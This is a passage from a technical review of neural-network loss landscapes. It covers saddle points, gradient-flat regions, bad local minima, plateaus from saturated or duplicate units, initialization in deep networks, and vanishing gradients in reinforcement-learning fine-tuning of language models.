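For random functions, the support comes from statistical physics. A random Gaussian function gives every point in a space a height, and the heights at any set of points jointly follow a normal distribution. In 2007 the physicists Alan Bray and David Dean calculated the properties of the critical points of smooth functions of this kind in many dimensions. *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2014), an earlier report of the same project, explains the result at length. The number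 of critical points grows exponentially with the dimension, and nearly all of them lie close to a single rising curve of height against index. High critical points have many negative eigenvalues, and those with index 0 are almost as low as the global minimum.

A minimum needs every eigenvalue of the Hessian to be positive. As a rough intuition, if each sign were decided by an independent toss of a fair coin, a critical point of a function of 100 variables would be a minimum with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

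Bray and Dean also derived that the eigenvalues follow a semicircular distribution whose centre depends on the height of the critical point. At the global minimum all the eigenvalues are positive, and the centre moves down as the height increases. When the centre is half a radius above zero, about 20% of the eigenvalues are negative. When it is at zero, half are negative, and about 13% lie within a tenth of a radius of zero. The surface is nearly flat in those directions, so a typical high saddle lies on a plateau.

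This calculation counts all the critical points in a region, but it does not show which ones a descent from a typical starting point would approach. Rare minima could still matter if many descents led to them.

### Do network losses resemble random functions?

Dauphin and colleagues tested the resemblance on small networks that classified handwritten digits from MNIST and colour photographs from CIFAR-10, all shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. They searched for critical points with Newton's method because it is attracted to saddles and can therefore find critical points of any index.

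For the digits, they ran 200 searches. Half started from weights that a training run had reached after up to 20 passes through the data, with a little noise added, and half started from random weights. For the photographs, they trained 100 networks for between 10 and 300 passes and then searched for a critical point near each one.

In both cases the index rose with the loss, and the points lay close to a curve. The distribution of eigenvalues shifted towards negative values as the loss rose, though it did not quite follow a semicircle. It also had a tall peak at zero, which Dauphin and colleagues took as a sign of a plateau around every critical point.

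These findings depend on the searches having reached critical points. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, give reasons to doubt that they did. A Newton search uses the curvature to predict where the slope will reach zero. If the gradient g points in a direction with no curvature, so that Hg = 0, the slope is not changing along that direction and the search cannot make this prediction. Frye and colleagues call this a gradient-flat point, and the gradient there can be far from zero.

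One of their examples, reduced to a single variable, is x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x. Its slope is x³ − 6x + 9, which is zero only at x = −3. The slope also has a local minimum of about 3.3 at x = √2. A search that starts at x = 3 and keeps reducing the slope will stop at √2, where the function still clearly slopes upward.

Frye and colleagues first tested their search method on a linear network whose critical points are known exactly. The method recovered the true relation between loss and index when they accepted only points with a squared gradient norm below 10⁻¹⁰, but it gave a badly wrong relation when the cutoff was 10⁻².

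They then ran 100 searches on a nonlinear network with two hidden layers, which learned to reproduce MNIST digits shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Only 14 searches ended at likely critical points, while 28 ended in gradient-flat regions and 58 at neither. Yet when they plotted loss against index for the most gradient-flat point from each search, they got the same kind of rising curve as in 2014. The likely critical points did not follow that curve. They had a low index and the same loss as a network with all its weights at zero.

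The 2014 paper gives no cutoff for the gradient norm, so its curve may describe gradient-flat points. In his thesis, *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions*, Frye (2020) concludes that the famous results "need an asterisk". This uncertainty removes most of the direct evidence that the critical points of networks are arranged like those of random functions. Saddles may still be common, and SGD would also be slow at a gradient-flat point if the gradient there were tiny.

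Network Hessians also have many eigenvalues that are exactly zero. In random Gaussian functions, whose Hessian eigenvalues follow a semicircular distribution, an eigenvalue of exactly zero has probability zero. In the two-layer chain, for example, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ does not change the output. The minima therefore form a curve, and the Hessian at w₁ = w₂ = 1 has eigenvalues 2 and 0.

Frye describes a later model that adds a second random matrix, with no negative eigenvalues, to reproduce the many zeros and the few large positive values. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) offers an explanation based on symmetry instead of randomness. He treats a trained network as a disturbed version of a nearby, highly symmetric configuration, whose symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be zero or equal. The disturbance separates these eigenvalues into the large bulk near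 zero and the isolated large values that researchers observe.

Saddles can be common without randomness. In 1989 Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved that a linear network with one hidden layer has saddles but no local minima except global ones. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) calculates the number and positions of the saddles in a simple model of learning without labels, and supports the view that saddles are abundant and may hinder learning.

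### Bad local minima exist

The random-function picture also implies that poor local minima should be extremely rare. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu, 2016) constructs some. The smallest example uses ten data points and a sigmoid network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, which has nine weights and biases. At one setting of the weights, all nine Hessian eigenvalues are positive, from 0.0008 to 6.4, so this setting is a local minimum. The network classifies four of the ten data points correctly there, with a loss of 0.58. A different setting gets eight right, with a loss of 0.38.

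The example was hard to find. Świrszcz and colleagues fixed the weights and moved the data points by gradient descent until the weights became a critical point. When they started with random data, that point was almost always a saddle. Their difficulty is some evidence that bad minima are unusual, even in a network this small.

ReLU networks have a much simpler kind of bad minimum. If the biases of one layer are so negative that all its units output 0 for every training example, no gradient passes through the layer. Small changes to the weights then either leave the loss unchanged or only move the network's constant output away from its best value.

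More elaborate constructions produce bad local minima without dead units. *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (2022) describes a class of training problems in which such minima exist for almost any target values, at any depth and width. The construction uses weights for which every activation function is linear over the values it receives from the training data. Near these weights, the network can only produce linear functions of its input on that data, so the best linear fit is a local minimum, even though a nonlinear function would fit better.

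These results rule out the strong claim that large networks have no bad local minima. The weaker claim, that training from ordinary starting weights rarely ends in one, has to be tested by experiment. Świrszcz and colleagues ran gradient descent from random weights on a classification task with four data points. It found a perfect solution in 16% of runs with two hidden ReLUs and in 86% with seven. Adam, an adaptive method, did worse at both sizes. Extra units made failure less common, as the 2014 argument would predict, but these networks are tiny.

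### What saddle-free Newton gained

Dauphin and colleagues supported the other two premises, that training passes near saddles and slows down there, by comparing optimizers. They derived saddle-free Newton by asking how far a linear approximation of the loss can be trusted. Their answer was to let the step p go only as far as the second-order term stays small. To keep this limit easy to compute, they replaced the Hessian H with |H|, which has the same eigenvectors but the absolute values of the eigenvalues. Minimising the linear approximation under a limit on pᵀ|H|p gives the step

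p = −η·|H|⁻¹·g

The step is short in directions of strong curvature, upward or downward, and long in directions that are nearly flat.

Dauphin and colleagues could compute these steps exactly for the networks trained on shrunken images. They compared the method with SGD and with damped Newton, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue to make them all positive. The three performed about equally well on the smallest network, but saddle-free Newton reached a much lower training error than the other two as the networks grew.

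They also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on full-size digits. It had seven hidden layers, and its Hessian was too large to compute, so they restricted saddle-free Newton to 500 directions chosen to capture the largest eigenvalues. SGD stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Switching to saddle-free Newton reduced the error to 0.57, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier method. A recurrent network with 120 hidden units, trained to predict text one character at a time, also improved sharply after the same switch.

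In each case the loss could still fall where SGD had stalled, but SGD need not have stalled at a saddle. Dividing by |λ| also lengthens steps in directions of small positive curvature, so saddle-free Newton can make faster progress than SGD in a valley with no saddle. In the narrow valley where gradient descent needs at least 47 steps, saddle-free Newton is the same as Newton's method and reaches the minimum in one step.

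A comparison with damped Newton is more informative, since that method also speeds up progress along valleys. Dauphin and colleagues tried it on the recurrent network, starting from the point where SGD had stalled, without much success. This suggests that negative curvature mattered, but it isn't conclusive, because the damping constant must exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue, and a constant that large also shortens the steps along a valley floor.

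### Where training goes

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, looked for obstacles more directly by computing the loss along a straight line from a network's initial weights to its trained weights. In most of their seven models, which included image classifiers and an LSTM, the loss fell smoothly along the whole line. A convolutional network had one low barrier near the start. A generative model had a poor local minimum on the line, but SGD's path stayed far from it.

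SGD does not follow this line, so Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted the loss between the line and SGD's actual path. One classifier's path ran through a narrow canyon with steep walls. They found no sign that saddles or local minima had slowed SGD in any model, and suggested that poorly conditioned curvature and noisy gradients are the main difficulties. They acknowledged that they had studied only networks that train well, which may be the ones with easy loss surfaces.

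The loss can also fall smoothly along the line when a saddle slows training, because the straight-line test shows the shape of the surface but not how long SGD spends on each part of it. In the two-layer chain, the line from (0.01, 0.01) to (1, 1) starts right beside the saddle at the origin, and the loss falls all along it. Gradient descent with η = 0.01 still needs about 400 steps to raise both weights to 0.5.

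The smooth slopes also did not carry over to larger image classifiers. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, reproduced them on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet dataset, the loss stayed near its initial value along most or all of the line. Frankle also drew lines from partly trained weights to the final ones. For two CIFAR-10 networks, these lines met a barrier of higher loss after only 16 of 62,560 training steps. The barriers disappeared later in training. They make it harder to say that SGD succeeds because the surface is simple, but SGD does not follow these lines, so the barriers are not evidence that saddles slow it down.

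The gradient norm during training is a better guide to whether a run comes near a critical point. In the autoencoder that Frye and colleagues studied, the squared gradient norm stayed between 10⁻⁴ and 50 during ordinary training. It was below 10⁻¹⁰ at their likely critical points and 2×10⁻⁵ at a gradient-flat point where one search ended, both smaller than any value reached in training.

Negative curvature at the end of training need not do any harm. Sankar and Balasubramanian (2017), in *Are Saddles Good Enough for Deep Learning?*, computed every Hessian eigenvalue of a digit classifier with 19,885 weights. After training with momentum, about 2,400 eigenvalues were negative, yet the network classified 96% of the digits correctly. They concluded that networks converge to "degenerate" saddles, by which they mean saddles with some zero eigenvalues, whether or not others are negative. They stopped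 training when the error barely changed from one pass to the next, so the final points may not have been critical points. Their counts include every negative eigenvalue, however close to zero.

### Negative curvature in current language models

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the negative eigenvalues in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*. They define saddleness as the size of the most negative eigenvalue divided by the largest positive one. At a critical point of a random function where the semicircle of eigenvalues is centred on zero, the saddleness would be about 1.

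Cai and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. They used AdamW, a variant of Adam, and rescaled the Hessian to match AdamW's steps. The smallest eigenvalue was negative throughout, but the saddleness stayed below 0.1 after the warm-up phase, in which the learning rate rises from near zero.

*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* reports a different pattern in a model with 150 million parameters. After a similar rescaling, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 sequences, and much larger at 1,024. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in one type of layer. The likely cause is nearly dead neurons, whose gradients are so small that Adam's rescaling divides by almost zero and greatly magnifies the curvature. Plain SGD depends on the Hessian without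 this rescaling, and the largest eigenvalues of that Hessian matched those of an approximation that leaves out negative curvature.

The largest model with a published measurement of this kind is OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) found "extremely large negative eigenvalues" in it, but describes the plot as "only indicative". The calculation used short passages from a public collection of encyclopedia text, so its loss surface differs from the one OpenAI trained the model on. Estimates from a single mini-batch, which are common at this scale, also exaggerate negative curvature. Cai and colleagues point out that the smallest eigenvalue of a mini-batch Hessian is on average no higher than that of the full Hessian and can be much lower.

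A saddle point must have zero gradient, so a negative eigenvalue alone does not establish one. The 50-layer chain has negative curvature at w = 0.9, but the surface there slopes down towards the minimum. Even near a saddle, a saddleness of 0.1 need not cause a long delay. For full-batch gradient descent at the stability threshold, η times the sharpness is 2, so η times the size of the most negative eigenvalue is 0.2. The distance from the saddle along the corresponding eigenvector then grows by 20% per step, or a thousandfold in 38 steps. With a saddleness of 0.001, the same growth would take about 3,500 steps.

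## Plateaus and what produces them

A plateau can cover most of the distance that training has to travel, whereas a saddle slows SGD only nearby. In the 50-layer chain, the gradient is smaller than 0.001 in magnitude at every weight between 0 and 0.8, even though the only critical point in that range is w = 0. The loss there is about 0.5, while the minimum is 0.

### Flat surfaces and flat loss curves

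A flat minimum has a tiny gradient too, but the loss there is already about as low as it can go. For example, moving along the curve of minima in the two-layer chain doesn't lower the loss.

Plateaus and the floors of narrow valleys both slope gently, but a valley's steep sides limit the learning rate. On a plateau, the curvature is small in every direction, so a larger step would be safe while the weights stay there.

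The loss curve, the graph of the loss against the number of training steps, can also be flat where the surface is steep. If gradient descent starts at (1, 1) in the earlier valley 0.1x₁² + 2x₂² with η = 0.5, the steep coordinate x₂ jumps between 1 and −1 forever while x₁ shrinks to 0. The loss levels off at 2, but the gradient norm stays at about 4. Halving η brings x₂ to the minimum at 0 in one step.

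Mini-batch noise has a similar effect. Suppose the loss is x²/2 and every gradient contains a random error with variance 1. SGD eventually fluctuates around the minimum at an average loss of 0.026 with η = 0.1, and 0.013 with η = 0.05. For a parabola with curvature λ and gradient noise of variance s², the average loss is ηs²/(2(2 − ηλ)), which is roughly proportional to η when η is small.

| Situation | Full gradient | Effect of halving η | Effect of doubling η |
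|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | tiny | half the speed | twice the speed |
| Flat minimum | tiny | almost none | almost none |
| Valley floor | small | half the speed | may diverge |
| Oscillation | large | loss drops quickly | diverges |
| Noise | small, but mini-batch gradients are large | loss settles lower | loss settles higher or diverges |

### Saturated and inactive units

The sigmoid is nearly flat for large positive and negative inputs. A sigmoid output unit with an input of −10 outputs 0.000045. If the target is 1, half the squared error is close to its maximum of 0.5, but its slope with respect to the input is only −0.000045, so the unit barely learns.

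This plateau depends on the loss as well as the unit. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct answer. Its slope for the same unit is −0.99995, because the logarithm is steep where the sigmoid is flat. This steepness offsets the flatness only at the output, so a saturated hidden unit still multiplies the error signal by its own tiny slope.

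A ReLU is "dead" if its input is negative for every training example. The weights leading into it get no gradient because its slope is 0, and those leading out of it get none because its output is 0. Only a change in earlier layers can revive such a unit, so SGD can't revive one in the first hidden layer, where the inputs are fixed. A single dead unit makes the gradient 0 in only a few directions and leaves the surface as steep as before in the others.

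Rounding can also flatten a surface that has a slope in exact arithmetic. A classifier or language model computes a number called a logit for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Let m be the margin, the correct answer's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the others. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope with respect to the correct logit is

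−e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))

The slope is never exactly 0, but standard software computes the correct answer's probability as 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, and then subtracts 1. When e^(−m) is too small to change the 1 it is added to, the computed loss and slope are both 0. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) named this Softmax Collapse. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) reports that it begins at a margin of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, it begins at 5.5, when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99.6%.

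The training loss at a margin of 16.6 is only 6×10⁻⁸, so by that measure this is a flat minimum. It matters because a network can fit its training examples long before it handles new ones. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113 on 40% of all pairs, with no penalty on large weights. It fitted those pairs perfectly but stayed at chance on the rest. With more training pairs, accuracy on new pairs began to rise, then stopped when Softmax Collapse set in, which happened later in 64-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic.

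Two interventions support rounding as the cause. Setting the correct answers' gradients to zero by hand stopped the improvement in much the same way. Replacing the exponentials with a function that grows only linearly let the network generalize from the original 40%.

Plain SGD may take a very long time to reach this region. If the margin were a single adjustable weight, gradient descent with η = 1 would need about 16 million steps to raise it to 16.6. Adam gets there much sooner because it enlarges small gradients. But the rounding disrupts Adam's updates by removing the correct answer's gradient while leaving those of the wrong answers. Barron and colleagues trained a network with AdamW to compute a² + b² modulo 97. When the margin reached the threshold, the loss spiked and test accuracy fell from 61% to 23%. With a formula that computes the small gradient directly, accuracy rose smoothly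 to 85%.

### Duplicate hidden units

Two hidden units with the same incoming and outgoing weights compute the same thing, receive the same gradients and stay identical. Random initialization prevents exact duplicates, but nearly identical units are enough to produce a plateau.

In 1995 the physicists David Saad and Sara Solla analysed how units become so similar. In their model, one network (the student) learns from examples that another (the teacher) has labelled, and uses each example once. When the number of inputs is very large, a set of differential equations describes the training. At first, every student unit learns roughly the same mixture of all the teacher's units. During this symmetric phase the error hardly changes. Small differences between the student units slowly grow, until each unit specialises in a different teacher unit and the error falls again.

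The units are similar early on because tanh(w·x) is close to w·x when the weights are small. The gradient for a unit's incoming weights is then its outgoing weight times the average of the error multiplied by x. That average is the same for all units, so SGD moves all their incoming weights along the same line. Differences between the units affect the gradient only through the curved part of tanh, which is tiny at first.

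Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari showed in 2000 that duplicate units create entire lines of critical points. The smallest case is a network with one input and two tanh units, whose output is v₁·tanh(w₁x) + v₂·tanh(w₂x). The construction goes as follows:

1. Train a network with one unit, v·tanh(wx), to its best weights. Let r be its output minus the target. Because the gradient is zero, the averages of r·tanh(wx) and r·x·tanh′(wx) over the data are both zero (assuming v is not 0).
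2. Split the unit in two. Both copies keep the incoming weight w, and their outgoing weights are av and (1 − a)v. The output is the same for every value of a.
3. The gradient for each outgoing weight is the first average. The gradient for each incoming weight is the second average times av or (1 − a)v. All four are zero.

The larger network therefore has a line of critical points, one for each a, at the loss of the best smaller network. To leave the line, the incoming weights have to separate. If they move apart by a distance s while their average, weighted by a and 1 − a, stays at w, the loss changes by approximately

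½·a(1 − a)·v·B·s²

where B is the average of r·x²·tanh″(wx). The factor a(1 − a) is positive when a is between 0 and 1 and negative outside that range. If v·B is negative, an even split is a saddle and the loss falls as the two units separate. If v·B is positive, an even split is a local minimum, and the saddles are the splits whose outgoing weights have opposite signs. The curvature fades to zero as a approaches 0 or 1, where one copy has no effect on the output.

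In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) trained the two-unit network on a target that needs only one unit, 2·tanh(x). They drew 100 inputs from a normal distribution and ran full-batch gradient descent for two million steps, once with exact targets and once with noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to the targets. In both runs, the weights first approached a region where the network reduces to a smaller one, and the loss stayed flat. The weights then moved close to values that reproduce the target function, where they slowed down again. With exact targets, the loss eventually started falling again. With noisy targets, it stayed almost level while the weights drifted towards a solution that fits the noise.

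Only the first of the noisy run's two flat stretches is a plateau. The second is close to a flat minimum, because the noise alone contributes an average loss of 0.02 at the target function, and four weights can't fit much of the noise in 100 examples. Maleknia and Sato found two unstable directions along the plateau and typically one near the target function. They associate these directions with positive eigenvalues of the Hessian, but their interpretation makes sense only if they reversed the Hessian's sign, since the loss falls along directions of negative curvature.

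They describe this sequence of two saddle-like regions and a final attractor as typical of such networks, but this is a conjecture based on evidence from very small ones. Randomness does not always help the units separate. Maleknia and Sato cite a 2022 study by Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara in which the noise of learning from one example at a time synchronised the units and made the plateaus worse at certain levels of variance in the data.

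### Deep networks at their starting weights

Glorot and He initialization keep only the average squared signal constant, and a typical network can be far from that average. Suppose each layer multiplies the signal by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but two layers with one factor of each kind multiply the signal by 0.75, so the signal in a typical deep network shrinks. The average stays at 1 only because a few networks have mostly factors of 1.5, which make their signals enormous.

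Orvieto and colleagues analyzed a chain in which each layer has its own weight, drawn uniformly between −τ and τ. For an input of 1, the size of the output after L layers is a product of L independent factors, each τ times a uniform random number between 0 and 1. Its mean is (τ/2)^L and its mean square is (τ²/3)^L.

We can estimate the median output using logarithms. The negative logarithm of a uniform random number between 0 and 1 averages 1, so the sum of L of them is close to L when L is large. The logarithm of the output is then about L·ln τ − L, so a typical output is about (τ/e)^L. The exact median is about 1.4 times this value.

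| τ, for 50 layers | Mean output size | Mean square | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| √3 ≈ 1.73 (Glorot) | 0.00075 | 1 | 2×10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8×10⁶ | 3×10⁻⁷ |
| e ≈ 2.72 | 4.6×10⁶ | 3.7×10¹⁹ | 1.4 |

At τ = 2, the mean output is exactly 1 at any depth, but half of all 50-layer chains have an output below 3×10⁻⁷. No value of τ keeps the mean, mean square and median all stable.

Orvieto and colleagues then proved that the gradient and the Hessian vanish together if τ is below e. As L grows, with probability 1, every entry of the gradient and every off-diagonal entry of the Hessian shrinks at least as fast as (τ/e)^(L−1), and the Hessian's diagonal entries shrink like the square of that. If τ is above e, all these entries explode.

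The diagonal entries are much smaller because the output is linear in each separate weight, so its second derivative with respect to any one weight is zero and only the squared slope remains. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. Since that sum is almost zero here, the Hessian must have both positive and negative eigenvalues. In a 50-layer chain with every weight at 0.5, one eigenvalue is −1.7×10⁻¹³ and the other 49 are 3.6×10⁻¹⁵, so the surface around the starting point is saddle-shaped but almost flat.

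A small gradient alone need not cause a long delay. Near a saddle, the gradient along the downhill direction grows at each step by a percentage proportional to the size of the negative curvature. If that curvature is strong, even a tiny gradient soon becomes large, but if it is close to zero, the gradient stays tiny for a long time. Orvieto and colleagues therefore argue that both vanishing gradients and vanishing curvature are needed to adequately explain why very deep networks are hard to train with plain SGD.

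Their argument depends on the learning rate η not rising to compensate for the small gradients. The plateau's low curvature would allow huge steps, but the same η has to work near the minimum, where it must stay below 0.04 for this chain. RMSprop, an adaptive method that enlarges its steps where gradients are small, escapes the plateau quickly.

Width reduces the gap between the mean and the median, because each layer then averages over many random weights. For a linear network of width d with normally distributed weights and Glorot initialization, the squared length of the signal has a mean of 1 (for an input of length 1) and a variance of

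(1 + 2/d)^L − 1

The median of any quantity lies within one standard deviation of its mean, so a small variance also keeps the median close to 1. To guarantee a median between 0.5 and 1.5, the variance must be at most 0.25, which for 50 layers requires a width of about 450. In general, the width must grow at least in proportion to the depth. (The theorem prints this condition as d = O(L), which normally sets an upper limit on d, but the proof derives a lower one.)

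Narrower networks might in principle escape the problem, since the condition is only sufficient, but in experiments they did not. In ReLU networks whose width grew only as the square root of depth, gradients and curvature vanished despite He initialization, while in wide networks both stayed stable. Orvieto and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 128 layers of 32 units on small images of clothing, and SGD had trouble leaving the plateau.

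Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, follow the rule less closely. On 7 × 7 pixel images, gradients vanished even when width grew in proportion to depth, though more slowly. The cause was the border of zeros that these networks add around an image. Filling the border with pixels from the opposite edge instead reduced the effect. The last layers of standard image classifiers also work at 7 × 7 resolution. When Orvieto and colleagues removed normalization and residual connections from these classifiers, gradients vanished in the deep ones, and neither doubling the number of channels nor using larger filters prevented it.

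### Rewards that barely vary

Current language models have residual connections and normalization, which largely remove this plateau at the start of training. Another kind can appear later, during reinforcement learning. At that stage the model samples answers to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and each update raises the probability of answers that scored above average. The loss is minus the expected reward V. For one prompt, the gradient of V is the average over sampled answers y of

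(r(y) − V)·∇log p(y)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and p(y) is the model's probability of giving it. If all the likely answers earn the same reward, r(y) − V is zero for each of them and the gradient vanishes. This happens whether the shared reward is high or low. If it is high, the model has reached a flat minimum. If it is low, the model is on a plateau.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into a bound in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The gradient norm for a prompt is at most 6nγ·s^(2/3), where n is the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), γ is the largest factor by which a change in the weights can change the logits, and s is the standard deviation of the reward.

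The simplest case is a model that gives the right answer with probability p = σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid, and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is p, so its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the reward. At p = 0.0001, in the flat tail of the sigmoid, the slope is about 0.0001. The cross-entropy loss used in supervised fine-tuning on a correct answer has a slope of almost −1 at the same point.

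Razin and colleagues found that in three of seven text-generation datasets, many prompts had almost no variation in reward and a low average. Reinforcement learning raised the reward on these prompts less than on others, but this could have been because the model never sampled a good answer. To rule this out, they built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the expected gradient exactly, and trained the models beforehand so that some correct labels were very unlikely. Reinforcement learning still failed to learn those examples in a reasonable time, with either SGD or Adam, while supervised training quickly succeeded. Since no sampling was involved, the objective itself must be flat for them.

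On a question-answering dataset, raising the learning rate to between 10 and 1,000 times the default reduced the average reward from 0.10 to between 0.01 and 0.05. Other prompts keep the overall gradient from being small, so a larger rate or Adam's rescaling mostly enlarges their contribution. A phase of supervised training before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.54. With 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the supervised steps, the model reached 96% of that reward.

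The flatness also depends on how widely a reward function spaces its scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that when the reward varies little, the higher derivatives of the objective vanish along with the gradient, so the gradient can't grow quickly. Vanishing curvature causes the same difficulty in deep chains. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using several reward models, which are networks that score answers. One ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.11. Training with this reward model improved the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate ones whose variances were between 0.31 and 0.63.

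Many current systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the reward part of the gradient is exactly zero. For a group of g answers, each right with probability p, the chance of this is

p^g + (1 − p)^g

With eight answers, it is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 and 92% at p = 0.01. *EP-GRPO* (2026) counted such groups in a run on mathematics problems with eight answers per group. They made up 59% of 16,882 training steps, rising from 54% early in training to 62% late. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a peak of 85%.

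These figures overstate how flat the surface is. At p = 0.1, the slope p(1 − p) is 0.09, more than a third of its maximum, yet 43% of groups are uniform and provide no signal. With 64 answers per group, only about 0.1% would be uniform. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore samples more answers to harder prompts. *DAPO* (2025) discards uniform groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full, which saves computation but drops most of the hard prompts.

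Sampling more answers per problem does not always help. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had answered either always correctly or always wrongly in 512 attempts. During training on these problems, the reward signal vanished and a penalty for moving away from the original model dominated the updates.

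A reward curve can level off because the model has reached its ceiling or because the training signal has disappeared. To tell which, *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends counting the uniform groups, in which every answer earns the same reward. If most groups are uniform, the signal has collapsed, and if the groups still vary, the model is at its ceiling. The count works less well for a model that gets nearly everything right, because its groups are uniform too. In the hardest run it describes, 70% of steps had a gradient of exactly zero. To fix this, it proposes partial credit, so that a better wrong answer earns more than a worse one.

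Partial credit can also create a plateau. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers a model that can succeed, fail or choose a fallback with an intermediate reward. If any of these outcomes has probability p, the gradient norm is at most a constant times 1 − p, so a model that nearly always chooses the fallback almost stops learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain how a model gets there. In their simplified model, each answer y has its own logit, which grows at the rate p(y)·(r(y) − V), where p(y) is the answer's probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the model's average reward. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has a probability of 0.1, and all others earn −1. The mediocre answer's logit then grows 89 times as fast as the best answer's. The model concentrates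 on the mediocre answer, the reward stops varying, and training stalls.

Shang and colleagues tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier for the model at first, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could lead it to learn both. When the two were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work. In some cases with one harder constraint, however, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so neither scheme is always safer.

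Long tasks can produce the same kind of plateau as deep chains. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model gets each one right with probability q, and it earns a reward of 1 only if every step is right. The expected reward is then q^50, which is the output of the 50-layer chain with q in place of w. At q = 0.5 its slope is 9×10⁻¹⁴, as on the chain's plateau. Supervised training on every step has a loss of −log q per step, whose slope at the same q is −2.

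Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, proved a version of this for a simplified one-layer transformer that can already carry out single steps. Beyond a critical task length, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small in the length, while supervised training on each step still works. Mixing short and long tasks can also get training off the plateau. Short tasks have a usable gradient, and learning them improves the skills that longer ones need. If each length is only a moderate multiple of the one before, the model moves from one to the next with much shorter delays. If the gaps are large, the model masters one length and then spends a long time on a plateau before it starts to improve on the next.

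## How long SGD stalls in a flat region

The delay from a flat region is the number of steps SGD spends in it. Near a strict saddle, the gradient grows by a steady percentage each step, which limits the delay. Near a degenerate saddle, that percentage is tiny at first, so SGD can stall for far longer.

### Escape time from a strict saddle

Suppose the weights are near a strict saddle whose most negative curvature is −|λ|, and let δ be their displacement from the saddle along the matching eigenvector. While the quadratic approximation holds, each full-gradient step multiplies this displacement by 1 + η|λ|. If escape means reaching a displacement of 1, the escape time T satisfies

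δ·(1 + η|λ|)^T = 1

and, when η|λ| is small,

T ≈ ln(1/δ)/(η|λ|)

With η = 0.01, |λ| = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the logarithm is 13.8 and η|λ| is 10⁻⁵, so T is about 1.4 million steps.

The starting point matters much less than the curvature. Starting a million times closer to the saddle, at δ = 10⁻¹², only doubles the number of steps needed to escape, while making |λ| ten times smaller multiplies it by ten. The escape is hard to predict from the loss curve, because at a displacement x the loss has fallen by only |λ|x²/2. Halfway through the 1.4 million steps, x is 0.001 and the loss has fallen by a millionth of its eventual drop, and after 90% of the steps it has fallen by 6% of that drop.

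The formula gives an infinite wait at δ = 0, but *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz et al., 2016) proves that full-batch gradient descent from a random starting point has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle. This holds if the curvature never exceeds some bound L in magnitude and η is below 1/L.

The function x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 has a strict saddle at the origin and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Gradient descent converges to the saddle only from points on the x-axis, which has zero area. In general, the points near a strict saddle from which gradient descent converges to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, so their volume is zero. When η is below 1/L, the more distant points that lead onto this surface also have zero volume, because each step is one-to-one with a smooth inverse, and tracing a set of zero volume back through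 such steps gives only sets of zero volume.

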